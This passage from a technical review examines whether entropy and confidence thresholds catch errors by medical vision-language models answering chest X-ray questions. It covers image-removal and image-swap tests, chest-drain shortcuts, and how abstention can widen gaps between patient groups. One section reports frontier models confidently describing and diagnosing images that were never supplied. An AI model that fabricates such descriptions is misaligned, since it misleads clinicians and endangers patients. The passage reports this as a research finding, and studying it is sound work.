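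The ensemble's failure may also be particular to these adapters. In the earlier version, the best adapter's accuracy on PadChest was 78.7%, and the other four scored 44.6%, 33.9%, 28.8% and 21.2%. Averaging one decent model with four that do worse than a coin toss won't produce a good score. For LLaVA-Rad, in the same version, the ensemble detected errors better than a single adapter (0.757 against 0.666). If the loading fault was real, it may have caused some of these failures, and the current version reports similar predictions of changed answers from all five starting points. But the current version's ensemble still did worse than the single model.

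### Errors with low entropy

A stricter threshold would remove some of the 23 wrong answers released at 80% coverage, but results from the earlier version give reason to doubt it would remove them all. Among that version's 87 lowest-entropy answers, a tenth of the total, 6 were wrong and 23 changed when the question was reworded. The share of changed answers stayed at about 26% when the threshold was tightened from 40% coverage to 10%. The current model is far better overall, so its rates of wrong and changed answers at the strictest thresholds are probably lower, though not necessarily zero.

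An error rate also counts a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm as equal mistakes. This matters more when most of the correct answers are the same, as in the earlier PadChest test. LLaVA-Rad scored 82.7% on that test by answering yes almost every time, which implies that about 83% of the reference answers were yes. If the current test uses the same questions and answers, a program that always answered yes would get about 83% right without looking at an X-ray, and an accuracy of 91% would be only about 8 percentage points better.

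Low entropy also doesn't show that an answer came from the image. In *PSF-Med*, the original MedGemma-4B gave the same answer to 66.4% of MIMIC-CXR questions when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey picture. Training for consistency could make this worse, because a model can give consistent answers by ignoring the image, although the accuracy term in the loss discourages that.

A test with damaged images in the earlier version is also ambiguous. The researchers added noise or blur, changed the contrast or brightness, or compressed the file. At the strongest settings, the fine-tuned model's expected calibration error was between 5.6% and 7.9%, compared with 6.1% on clean images. They counted this stability in the model's favour, but one would also expect it from a model that makes little use of the image. Mild noise did raise the error to 17.6%, so the images had some effect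 on the model.

### An independent test

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the New Haven lab, tested 12 vision-language models, including the original MedGemma-4B, on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. MedGemma-4B got 37.2% right. Of the eight uncertainty scores tried on it, the best had an error-detection AUROC of 0.578. That score used the probability of the chosen option, the closest of the eight to plain confidence. It was poorly calibrated, with stated confidence and accuracy differing by about 56 percentage points on average.

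The task was harder and more varied than yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and nobody had fine-tuned the model for it, so the two results can both be right. Uncertainty scores tended to work better for the more accurate of the 12 models. The best AUROC was 0.720, from the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which still got more than half the questions wrong. This fits the New Haven results, where the screen went from weak to strong as the model's accuracy rose. So a screen is likely to be least useful on the kinds of image the model handles worst.

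Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct." Accuracy fell sharply, but uncertainty barely rose, so a threshold would have let most of the new errors through. However, uncertainty on the original question did predict which correct answers would become wrong after the change.

SAIL Lab (2026) reports on its public leaderboard that even current flagship models typically change their answer on about one in ten of the hardest reworded pairs. The rate for ordinary questions should be lower. The leaderboard measures how often answers change, not whether entropy would have flagged those answers. The New Haven method also needs the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so it can't be used with a system that returns only text.

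## Chest X-ray answers that ignore the image

A model can give stable, low-entropy answers without using the X-ray. In a study published in March 2026, the same University of New Haven lab added a step to find such answers by removing the image and checking whether they change.

### Four groups of answers

The researchers asked a model each yes-or-no question with its X-ray, repeated it in five other wordings, and then asked it again without the image. An answer is consistent if every rewording gets the same reply, and image-reliant if the reply changes when the image is missing. The researchers used these two tests to sort answers into four groups, named Ideal, Fragile, Dangerous and Worst. The examples below come from the Targeted LoRA version of MedGemma-4B.

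| Group | Consistent? | Image-reliant? | Example question | Probability of "yes" with the X-ray | Without it | True answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Is there a nasogastric tube? | 0.82 | below 0.5 | Yes |
| Fragile | No | Yes | Are there infiltrates? | 0.07 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Dangerous | Yes | No | Is there any acute abnormality? | 0.07 | 0.18 | No |
| Worst | No | No | Is there a nasogastric tube? | 0.38 | 0.41 | Yes |

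The Fragile and Dangerous examples have the same confidence, 0.93, and so the same entropy, 0.254 nats. In the Fragile example, the model used the X-ray but missed the infiltrates, and it would have been right without the image. In the Dangerous example, the model was right but would have given the same answer without the X-ray. An entropy threshold therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

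The lab tested five configurations: MedGemma-4B as released, the Targeted LoRA version, a Full LoRA version with all 34 layers fine-tuned, and LLaVA-Rad-7B with and without fine-tuning. It used 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR and 861 from PadChest.

On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad as released changed only 1.5% of its answers when questions were reworded, the lowest rate in the study. The other 98.5% were Dangerous, so essentially every consistent answer stayed the same without the X-ray and none was Ideal. The model was also 82.5% accurate and had low entropy, so a hospital that checked accuracy, consistency and confidence would have passed it on all three. However, that accuracy means little, because the correct answer to 81% of the questions was "yes".

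Fine-tuning for consistency also raised MedGemma's Dangerous share on PadChest, from 9.1% as released to 53.8% with Targeted LoRA and 60.7% with Full LoRA. The researchers attributed the increase to shortcuts learned from the text. But the same kind of training lowered LLaVA-Rad's Dangerous share to 44.7% and raised its Ideal share to 29.9%, the highest in the study.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. An answer has to be consistent to count as Dangerous, so a model that changes 80% of its answers under rewording can't have a Dangerous share above 20%, however little it uses the image. The lab found a correlation of −0.89 between the rate of changed answers and the Dangerous share across the ten combinations of model and dataset, but the definitions alone should produce a fairly strong negative correlation. However, the researchers also report that the new Dangerous answers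 came from Fragile, which points to a loss of image use. An answer that had ignored the image all along and only became stable would have come from Worst instead.

### How many Dangerous answers are confident errors

A Dangerous answer can be correct, and in one configuration 99.6% of them were. An error screen needs to catch the Dangerous answers that are wrong, and there were many of these too. On PadChest, about 126 of LLaVA-Rad's 721 Dangerous answers were wrong, as were about 237 of the 523 from MedGemma with Full LoRA. The Full LoRA error rate was therefore 45%, not much better than a coin toss. LLaVA-Rad answered yes to almost everything, so its errors were probably nearly all false positives.

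The study found that Dangerous answers had lower mean entropy than Fragile ones, which suggests that an entropy threshold would have released the 237 errors. But a group's mean includes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the errors could have had some of the highest entropies in their group. The comparison is also biased, because small margins make answers easier to flip, so Fragile answers should have high entropy almost by definition. Comparing Dangerous answers with Ideal ones would be fairer, since both groups are stable.

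The lab's entropy study, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), provides better evidence. It reports the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) for the same three versions of MedGemma on PadChest. If a model's confidence ranked its answers at random, the AURC would on average equal its overall error rate, so the last two columns of the table show how the model's ranking compared with a random one.

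| MedGemma-4B | Dangerous share, March study | Error rate, entropy study | AURC, entropy study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 9.1% | 21.3% | 0.057 |
| Targeted LoRA | 53.8% | 8.6% | 0.019 |
| Full LoRA | 60.7% | 33.8% | 0.362 |

For Full LoRA, confidence was no better than a random order, so many of its errors must have ranked among its most confident answers. This is the clearest sign in either study of confident errors in a model that mostly ignores the image. Targeted LoRA had nearly as many Dangerous answers in the March study, though, and its confidence ranked errors well. A high Dangerous share therefore doesn't settle whether the screen will catch errors. (On MIMIC-CXR, where the lab had trained the models, Full LoRA's confidence was informative, with an AURC of 0.065 against an error rate of 15.8%. The ranking failed only at the new hospital.)

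### Reconciling the two chest X-ray studies

One study from this lab recommends a single entropy threshold, which cut errors to 3.3% when the model answered 80% of cases. The other warns that the most worrying answers can go undetected because their entropy is low. Both can be right, because a threshold can reduce the total number of errors and still miss these answers.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 are Dangerous, with 60 wrong; 200 are Ideal, with 20 wrong; and 200 are Fragile, with 180 wrong. The last figure is plausible, since almost all Fragile answers were wrong in some of the lab's models. Now suppose the Fragile answers have the highest entropy and the screen withholds all of them. The error rate falls from 26% to 10%, which benefits patients. But the share of released answers that are Dangerous, meaning they ignore the image, rises from 60% to 75%. Anyone who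 measured only errors would consider the screen a success until the hospital's mix of patients or questions changed.

The two studies also report different accuracies where they should match. MedGemma as released answered 78.7% of the 861 PadChest questions correctly in the entropy study and 42.3% in the March study. The suspected fault in loading PadChest's 16-bit images may be the cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan rescale the brightness range before converting the files to 8 bits, a step that the March study doesn't mention. Without it, the conversion can wash out most of the picture. If that happened, the models in the March study received nearly blank PadChest images, and removing them would have changed little.

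LLaVA-Rad's results fit this suspicion. It answered yes to 99.3% of PadChest questions in the entropy study's earlier version but 89.6% with the rescaling, so properly scaled images apparently changed about a tenth of its answers. The 98.5% figure is therefore probably too high, though perhaps not by much.

A loading fault can't explain everything, because MIMIC-CXR gave similar results. The Dangerous share was above 50% for four of the five configurations on MIMIC-CXR and three of the five on PadChest. With 98 questions, the MIMIC-CXR shares are imprecise, but they are unlikely to be caused by file formats.

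The studies may also differ in training. The March study describes fine-tuning for consistency, whereas the entropy study's training also rewarded accuracy. A direct test that would take little work is to rerun, without the X-rays, the questions behind the 689 PadChest answers that pass the entropy threshold at 80% coverage, and count the answers that stay the same.

### Removing the image

The lab recommends that every hospital evaluating such a model use this test, which requires one extra run per question. The lab would flag any answer that stays the same, right or wrong, and any model with a Dangerous share above 50%.

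That cutoff is hard to defend on PadChest, where the correct answer to 81% of the questions is yes. Suppose a flawless reader always guesses yes when forced to answer without the X-ray. Its correct yes answers don't change when the image is removed, so 81% of its answers count as Dangerous even though all of them are right. If it always guessed no without the X-ray, the figure would be 19%. The Dangerous share depends heavily on the answer a model gives by default, and a hospital can interpret it only alongside the share of test questions whose correct answer is yes.

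Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues audited eight open-weight systems on 2,548 chest X-ray questions and found that their default answers vary a lot (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026). With no image, MedGemma-1.5-4B answered yes to 8.1% of the questions about findings and Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.5%. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of them, and a refusal fits neither category in the lab's test. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, every answer these three models gave was no.

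The test also reduces each answer to yes or no. In the Dangerous example in the first table, the X-ray lowered the probability of an abnormality from 0.18 to 0.07. This made the model more confident in its answer, but the test recorded no effect because the answer stayed the same. When an answer does change, the test shows that something in the image mattered, but that could be a chest drain or a hospital's label rather than the disease.

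No version of the test can show for certain whether an answer ignored an image that was present, because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, nobody can tell this from the output alone. Comparing the answer with the one given without an image is a proxy, since a model might read the X-ray properly when it has one and guess the same answer when it doesn't.

### Measuring the divergence

To pick up changes in probability, the lab also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's outputs with and without the image:

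KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an answer with the image, q is its probability without the image, and the sum is over "yes" and "no". The divergence is zero when the image doesn't change these probabilities. It is about 0.05 for the Dangerous example and about 1.21 for the Fragile example. Across the study, the mean was 0.12 for Dangerous answers and 1.14 for Ideal ones.

The divergence detected Dangerous answers with an AUROC of 0.76, so it would put about one in four pairs of a Dangerous and a non-Dangerous answer in the wrong order. But the reference grouping came from the removal test, and where the two disagree, the divergence may be the better guide. For example, if an image raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.98, the answer doesn't change under the removal test, but the divergence is 0.42. Both measures rely on the same run without an image, so an odd default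 answer distorts them both.

### Blank images

Replacing the X-ray with a black image keeps the input in its usual form. In the March study, 97% to 100% of Dangerous answers stayed the same after this replacement. This adds little confirmation because the test closely resembles the original one, which removed the image. It mostly shows that the models treated a black image like a missing one.

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested several models with about seven billion parameters on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The models included the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version of it that others had trained further on medical images using reinforcement learning.

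| Accuracy | Original image | Grey image | Scrambled image | No image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Same model, trained further on medical images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Both models lose about 13 points when tested with the grey image. When the image is removed, the original model loses 22 points and the other only 4. A hospital that ran just one of these tests could conclude either that the models depend equally on the image or that the original depends on it much more.

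### Swapping in another patient

The March study replaced each X-ray with five others chosen at random. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal ones. The 77% figure is surprising because Ideal answers supposedly relied on the image. This can happen without any fault in the model, since two patients often have the same correct answer. But the model may also respond to the presence of an X-ray and depend little on what it shows.

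Lotfinia and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing replacement X-rays according to their labels. One swap used an X-ray for which the correct answer was the same, and the other used one for which it was the opposite. A model that read the X-rays correctly would keep every answer under the first swap and change every answer under the second. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so it changed no answers under either swap. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% of its correct answers under the first swap and 15.0% under the second, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 23.9% and 53.5%, which shows that it used the image, but it still kept almost half its correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

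Some of the answers in that half may still have used the image. With a yes-or-no question, changing the answer after the second swap means getting the new X-ray right. A model that uses the image but reads X-rays badly will fail to change many answers, so the second swap alone can't distinguish it from a model that ignores the image. Comparing the two swaps does show whether the model's answers follow the finding at all. But the two patients also differ in their devices and other diseases, and a model could be using those differences as a shortcut to the finding.

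To detect a model that ignores the image, counting how many answers change after an image swap works far better than comparing accuracy before and after. *ModaLens* (2026) made 427 image swaps on a medical benchmark, all of which changed the correct answer. The model changed its reply in 6.8% of cases, but accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 45.7%, because a reply that was wrong for the original image was often right for the replacement.

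### Hiding the finding

In the most specific check, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out only the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. For each model, a mask of the same size elsewhere on the X-ray changed fewer correct answers.

Those rates look less low when compared with radiologists' rates. Two radiologists read 100 of these cases with and without the mask, and it changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. Their instructions were to judge from the rest of the image when the mask hid the key region, and the rest often contained enough evidence to do so. An answer that stays the same when the mask is applied may therefore well be based on evidence in the image.

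In this experiment, every model that used the image was less confident, on average, in the correct answers that changed under the mask than in those that didn't. The averages were 95.0% and 99.7% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, and 82.3% and 93.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to withhold the answers that depended on the marked region and release the others. As with rewording, small margins explain part of this difference, but the effect for a hospital is the same regardless of the cause.

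Average confidence on wrong answers was also high, ranging from 80.7% to 98.0% across the systems with a confidence score. These 2026 evaluations tested fairly recent open-weight models and don't raise the doubts about file format that the March study does.

### Frontier models without the image

Larger commercial models also do well on medical image questions without the image, although how well varies greatly with the questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on cases from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 questions from an Italian medical exam and replaced the images with blanks. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran several benchmarks, including the 2,000 expert-level questions of MedXpertQA-MM. The no-image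 figures for MedXpertQA-MM below come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy with image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JAMA cases | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM cases | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM cases that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Italian exam | GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Italian exam | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
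| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Many of these questions include a written case history, and a good doctor could answer some of them without the image. That probably explains much of the JAMA result. It can't explain the result on the 175 NEJM cases, which Gu and colleagues chose because clinicians agreed that they needed the image and the text gave no clue. GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, where guessing among five options would give 20%. Shuffling the options lowered the score to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered it to 20%. So part of the model's original score came from the familiar set of options, and possibly from having seen the published cases in training.

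Asadi and colleagues say that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. In their table, Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three models on MedXpertQA-MM, kept only about 49% of its score on that benchmark. They also say that in every test, the accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy the images added. By their own figures, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 37.9% without images and gained another 39.9 points with them.

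Researchers trained a small text-only model, with three billion parameters, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The wording of the questions and options evidently gives away many of the answers, so high accuracy or confidence on that benchmark would be very weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

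This doesn't mean that frontier models ignore the images they are given. Gu and colleagues took 40 cases and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they present as a sign of brittleness. But a model that ignored the image would have repeated its old answers and scored at most about 17%, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image in a good share of cases.

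Frontier models often fail to mention that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied, and the models described the images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. In a hospital, a failed upload could produce a confident report of this kind. GPT-4o behaved more safely in the other two studies. Its accuracy on the 175 NEJM cases fell to 3.4% because it mostly refused to answer, so accuracy alone can be misleading here.

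GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Tests that use the first approach will therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

These studies measured accuracy, refusals and the wording of replies, so they don't show whether an entropy threshold would have flagged the image-free answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

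### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the entropy. In words, it is the information the image adds once the model knows the question. If 81% of answers are "yes", a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.81 has an average loss of 0.486 nats, so a perfect reading of every image can save at most that much. With evenly split answers the most it could save would be 0.693. If the wording also hints at the answer, the saving shrinks further, and training has little reason to make the model look. Such a model will also be most confident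 on the questions whose usual answer is most lopsided, and those are the ones where an entropy screen lets it through.

Ordinary training data also never includes a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns what to do with one. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. They tried this on ten base models, using questions about images ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents. When the image was invalid, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions as if nothing were wrong before this training, and 3% to 18% after it.

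Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which is also the mix-up most likely to happen in a hospital. Across four runs, the training also led one of the models to decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image.

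## Pleural effusion without a chest drain

A model can classify X-rays without using signs of the disease. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, is a well-known example. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube in the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. A drain is often easier to recognise than a small effusion, so a model that learns to detect drains can score well on ordinary hospital data while missing patients who have an effusion but no drain. These patients most need finding because their effusion may be undiagnosed, whereas a drain means a doctor has already acted.

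Drains cause the same problem in detecting a collapsed lung, which doctors also treat with a chest drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists drains alongside pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19.

A strong shortcut also raises confidence. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared two small networks trained on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. One was trained on the original images, while the other was trained on images with artificial features that always accompanied the disease and became overconfident. A drain is a less reliable sign of disease than those features, so it should raise confidence less.

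### Five datasets with known shortcuts

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to patients like these when a model answers only the cases in which it is more confident. It uses five datasets with known shortcuts and divides each into groups by the true label and the shortcut. For example, patients with an effusion and no support device form one group. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case. The models were standard at the time but are now old. They were DenseNet-121 for X-rays, ResNet-50 for photographs and BERT for text.

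| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as the model answers fewer cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Hair colour of celebrities | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

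Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so anyone who checked only the average would have thought the screen worked. On CelebA, the worst group tended to be blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. As the model became more selective, a larger share of its answers about the worst group were wrong. On MultiNLI, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

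CheXpert-device has 156,848 X-rays. Jones and colleagues chose the training images so that 90% had either both a device and an effusion or neither, which makes the shortcut stronger than in the full collection. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed an effusion without a device. As the model answered fewer cases, the worst group's accuracy first rose and then fell, and it never rose by much except at very low coverage, where the estimates are noisy. The paper plots these results without listing exact accuracies, so it is hard to say how large the fall was.

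The dataset also doesn't label chest drains separately. One label covers all support devices, so a patient with a pacemaker and an untreated effusion would count as having a device.

### How a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the margin. (It differs from the margin in the New Haven studies, which was the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".) For a two-answer model that gives its chosen answer probability p, they define confidence as

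c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 when p is 0.5, 1 when p is 0.88 and 2 when p is 0.98. It ranks answers in the same order as p. The margin is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin.

With a threshold τ, the model releases right answers with margins of τ or more and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of x or less, the accuracy of the released answers is

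A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The fraction divides the share of cases that the model both answers correctly and releases by the total share it releases.

Raising the threshold removes some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy improves if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The first answers removed have margins close to zero, where right and wrong answers are about equally common. If the model is wrong most of the time, removing equal numbers of each takes out a larger fraction of the right answers, so accuracy falls.

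Proposition 1 in the paper extends this from the first small step to every threshold. It assumes that the distribution of margins is symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F curves downwards everywhere to the left of the mean. Then accuracy never falls as τ rises if A(0) is at least one half, and never rises if A(0) is below one half. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy these conditions, but a distribution with a small, separate cluster of very confident errors may not.

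A confidence threshold raises accuracy for groups the model usually gets right and lowers it for groups it usually gets wrong. Average accuracy is normally well above 50%, which explains why abstention appears to help in most published results.

### A calculation with two groups

Suppose the margins of 90% of patients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% have an effusion without a drain, and their margins have a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. Since they all have the disease, the model's accuracy on this group is the share of effusions it finds among the patients it answers for.

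| | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest confidence released, as a probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Share of cases answered | 100% | 51% | 15% |
| Accuracy overall | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy in the majority | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy without a drain | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong answers released per 1,000 patients | 212 | 51 | 8 |
| Of these, from patients without a drain | 69 | 31 | 7 |

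Raising τ from 0 to 1 increases overall accuracy from 79% to 90% but lowers accuracy for patients without a drain from 31% to 18%. The screen catches about 86% of errors in the majority but only 55% of errors in patients without a drain. These patients' share of the released errors therefore rises from about a third to 60%, and reaches 85% at τ = 2.

The screen still reduces the number of untreated patients who get a wrong answer, from 69 to 31. Lower accuracy within a group doesn't mean that more of its patients come to harm, because a clinician now reads the withheld cases. But if doctors trust a released "no effusion" because the model is 90% accurate at this threshold, they will be wrong about most of the patients with an untreated effusion whose answers the screen releases.

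In this example, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated for the majority of patients. For patients without a drain, however, only 27% of answers given at a stated probability of 0.88 are right, and this share falls further as confidence rises. Confidence is informative for most patients but misleading for the rest, whereas in the printed marker example it carried no information about errors. About 82% of all answers given at 0.88 are right, so an overall calibration check would find a fairly small gap between confidence and accuracy.

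When τ is 1, the model also withholds an answer more often for patients without a drain (62%) than for the majority (48%). *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty often concentrates in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. A prompt reading by a radiologist may be better for these patients than the model's answer, but a long wait may be worse. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve.

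### When the group starts above 50%

The calculation resembles CelebA more than the X-rays. On CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy began above 50%, and its margins were skewed to the left (skewness −0.33), with a longer tail of confident errors. Neither proposition covers this case, because Proposition 1 requires symmetric margins and the second allows only right skew for a group above 50%. The first small increase in the confidence threshold must still raise accuracy, because right answers outnumber wrong ones at the start. After that, the tail of confident errors can make accuracy fall again, as it did on the X-rays.

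A group can improve and still fall further behind the others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a "group-agnostic reference". At every threshold, the reference releases as many right and wrong answers as the model does, but draws them at random, regardless of group. It cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are right, but it shows how each group would fare under a screen that had the same average accuracy and treated groups alike.

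Suppose that, in the calculation, the patients without a drain had a mean margin of 0.25. The model's accuracy on them would then be 60% with no threshold and 68% at τ = 1. With the group-agnostic reference, their accuracy at τ = 1 would be 84%. Most of the benefit goes to the majority, whose accuracy rises from 84% to 96%.

Jones and colleagues prove that a model cannot beat the reference in the worst group if that group's margins have the same log-concave shape as everyone else's (a normal curve is log-concave) but are shifted towards error. The X-ray margins were close to this pattern, and the model did significantly worse than the reference at every threshold. A worst group can do better than the reference if, for instance, its margins vary less than other people's, but this happened in only a minority of the settings the researchers simulated.

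The result has held up in part on newer models. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, all of which match images to text descriptions. They ran each model on Waterbirds with two sets of descriptions. In five of the six combinations, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference. For OpenAI's CLIP with detailed descriptions, the worst group's rate was 28.1%, against a reference of 22.7%. They found no such excess on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Neither dataset contains medical images.

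### Hard cases that do get low confidence

Abstention doesn't always widen accuracy gaps between patient groups in medical studies. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) trained networks to classify skin lesions and compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. They measured entropy over 60 predictions per image, with 20 dropout runs from each of three networks. The standard model was less accurate for one age group. As they removed the most uncertain answers, accuracy rose in both groups and the gap shrank.

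*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) also found low confidence where the model was weak. The study tested how well networks outlined tumours on scans from an outside dataset. Withholding the main network's least confident 30% of cases reduced complete failures from 28.8% of all cases to 7.2% of those that remained. Two thirds of the 35 withheld scans had tumours smaller than 5 mL. Part of the improvement didn't require a confidence score, though, because 22 of the withheld scans had empty outlines, which software could flag directly.

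The model probably fails on these groups for a different reason than it fails on patients without a drain. A small tumour gives the model little evidence, so its confidence is low, whereas a missing drain is evidence for the wrong answer, so the model can be wrong with high confidence. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a hospital needs to know why a group is difficult before relying on confidence to protect that group.

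Screening by confidence can also work poorly for patients with disease, even without a known shortcut. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of its training images. When the model answered only the 25% of images it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from normal images, 98.5% of which it identified correctly. It found only 61.1% of the abnormal ones, so nearly four in ten of the abnormal images it answered got a confident "normal". The researchers conclude that the model can reliably pick out confident normal cases, but a sensitivity of 61.1% makes that hard to accept for this test.

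### Training for the worst group

Since abstention tends to widen gaps that already exist, Jones and colleagues tried closing them first. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method from earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a group with 5% of the cases has little influence. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

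loss = max over groups g of (average loss in g)

If the model learns only to detect drains, its loss on effusions without drains stays high, so training concentrates on those patients until the model learns to use other evidence.

Group DRO greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between groups when the models answered every case. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the models became more selective, at close to the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The training objective doesn't include confidence, but the worst group's margins became much more like those of the other groups, with fewer confident errors.

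The method requires a group label for each training case. For the X-rays, this means recording whether each patient has a device as well as whether they have an effusion. The model doesn't need group labels once it is in use, but a hospital can correct only for shortcuts that someone has thought of and labelled.

Medical results since then have been less consistent. In Mehta and colleagues' skin-lesion test, group DRO improved overall accuracy, but a gap between the age groups remained, and for some rare lesions it grew slightly when the researchers withheld uncertain answers. One of these lesions, dermatofibroma, had just 24 test images per age group, so its result could easily be noise. On brain-tumour scans, group DRO did about as well as ordinary training. In predicting clinical scores for Alzheimer's disease, group DRO gave the best results of the three methods they tried, and the gap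 shrank as they withheld more answers.

The third method was to train on equal numbers from each group. For skin lesions, this narrowed the initial accuracy gap between groups but lowered overall accuracy, and the gap widened as the researchers removed uncertain answers. Groups with equal accuracy across all answers may therefore have unequal accuracy among the confident ones, so a hospital has to measure both.

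*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026), an audit of chest X-ray models, found that group DRO alone did not eliminate missed diagnoses of rare conditions in small subgroups.

### Correcting the scores of patients without a drain

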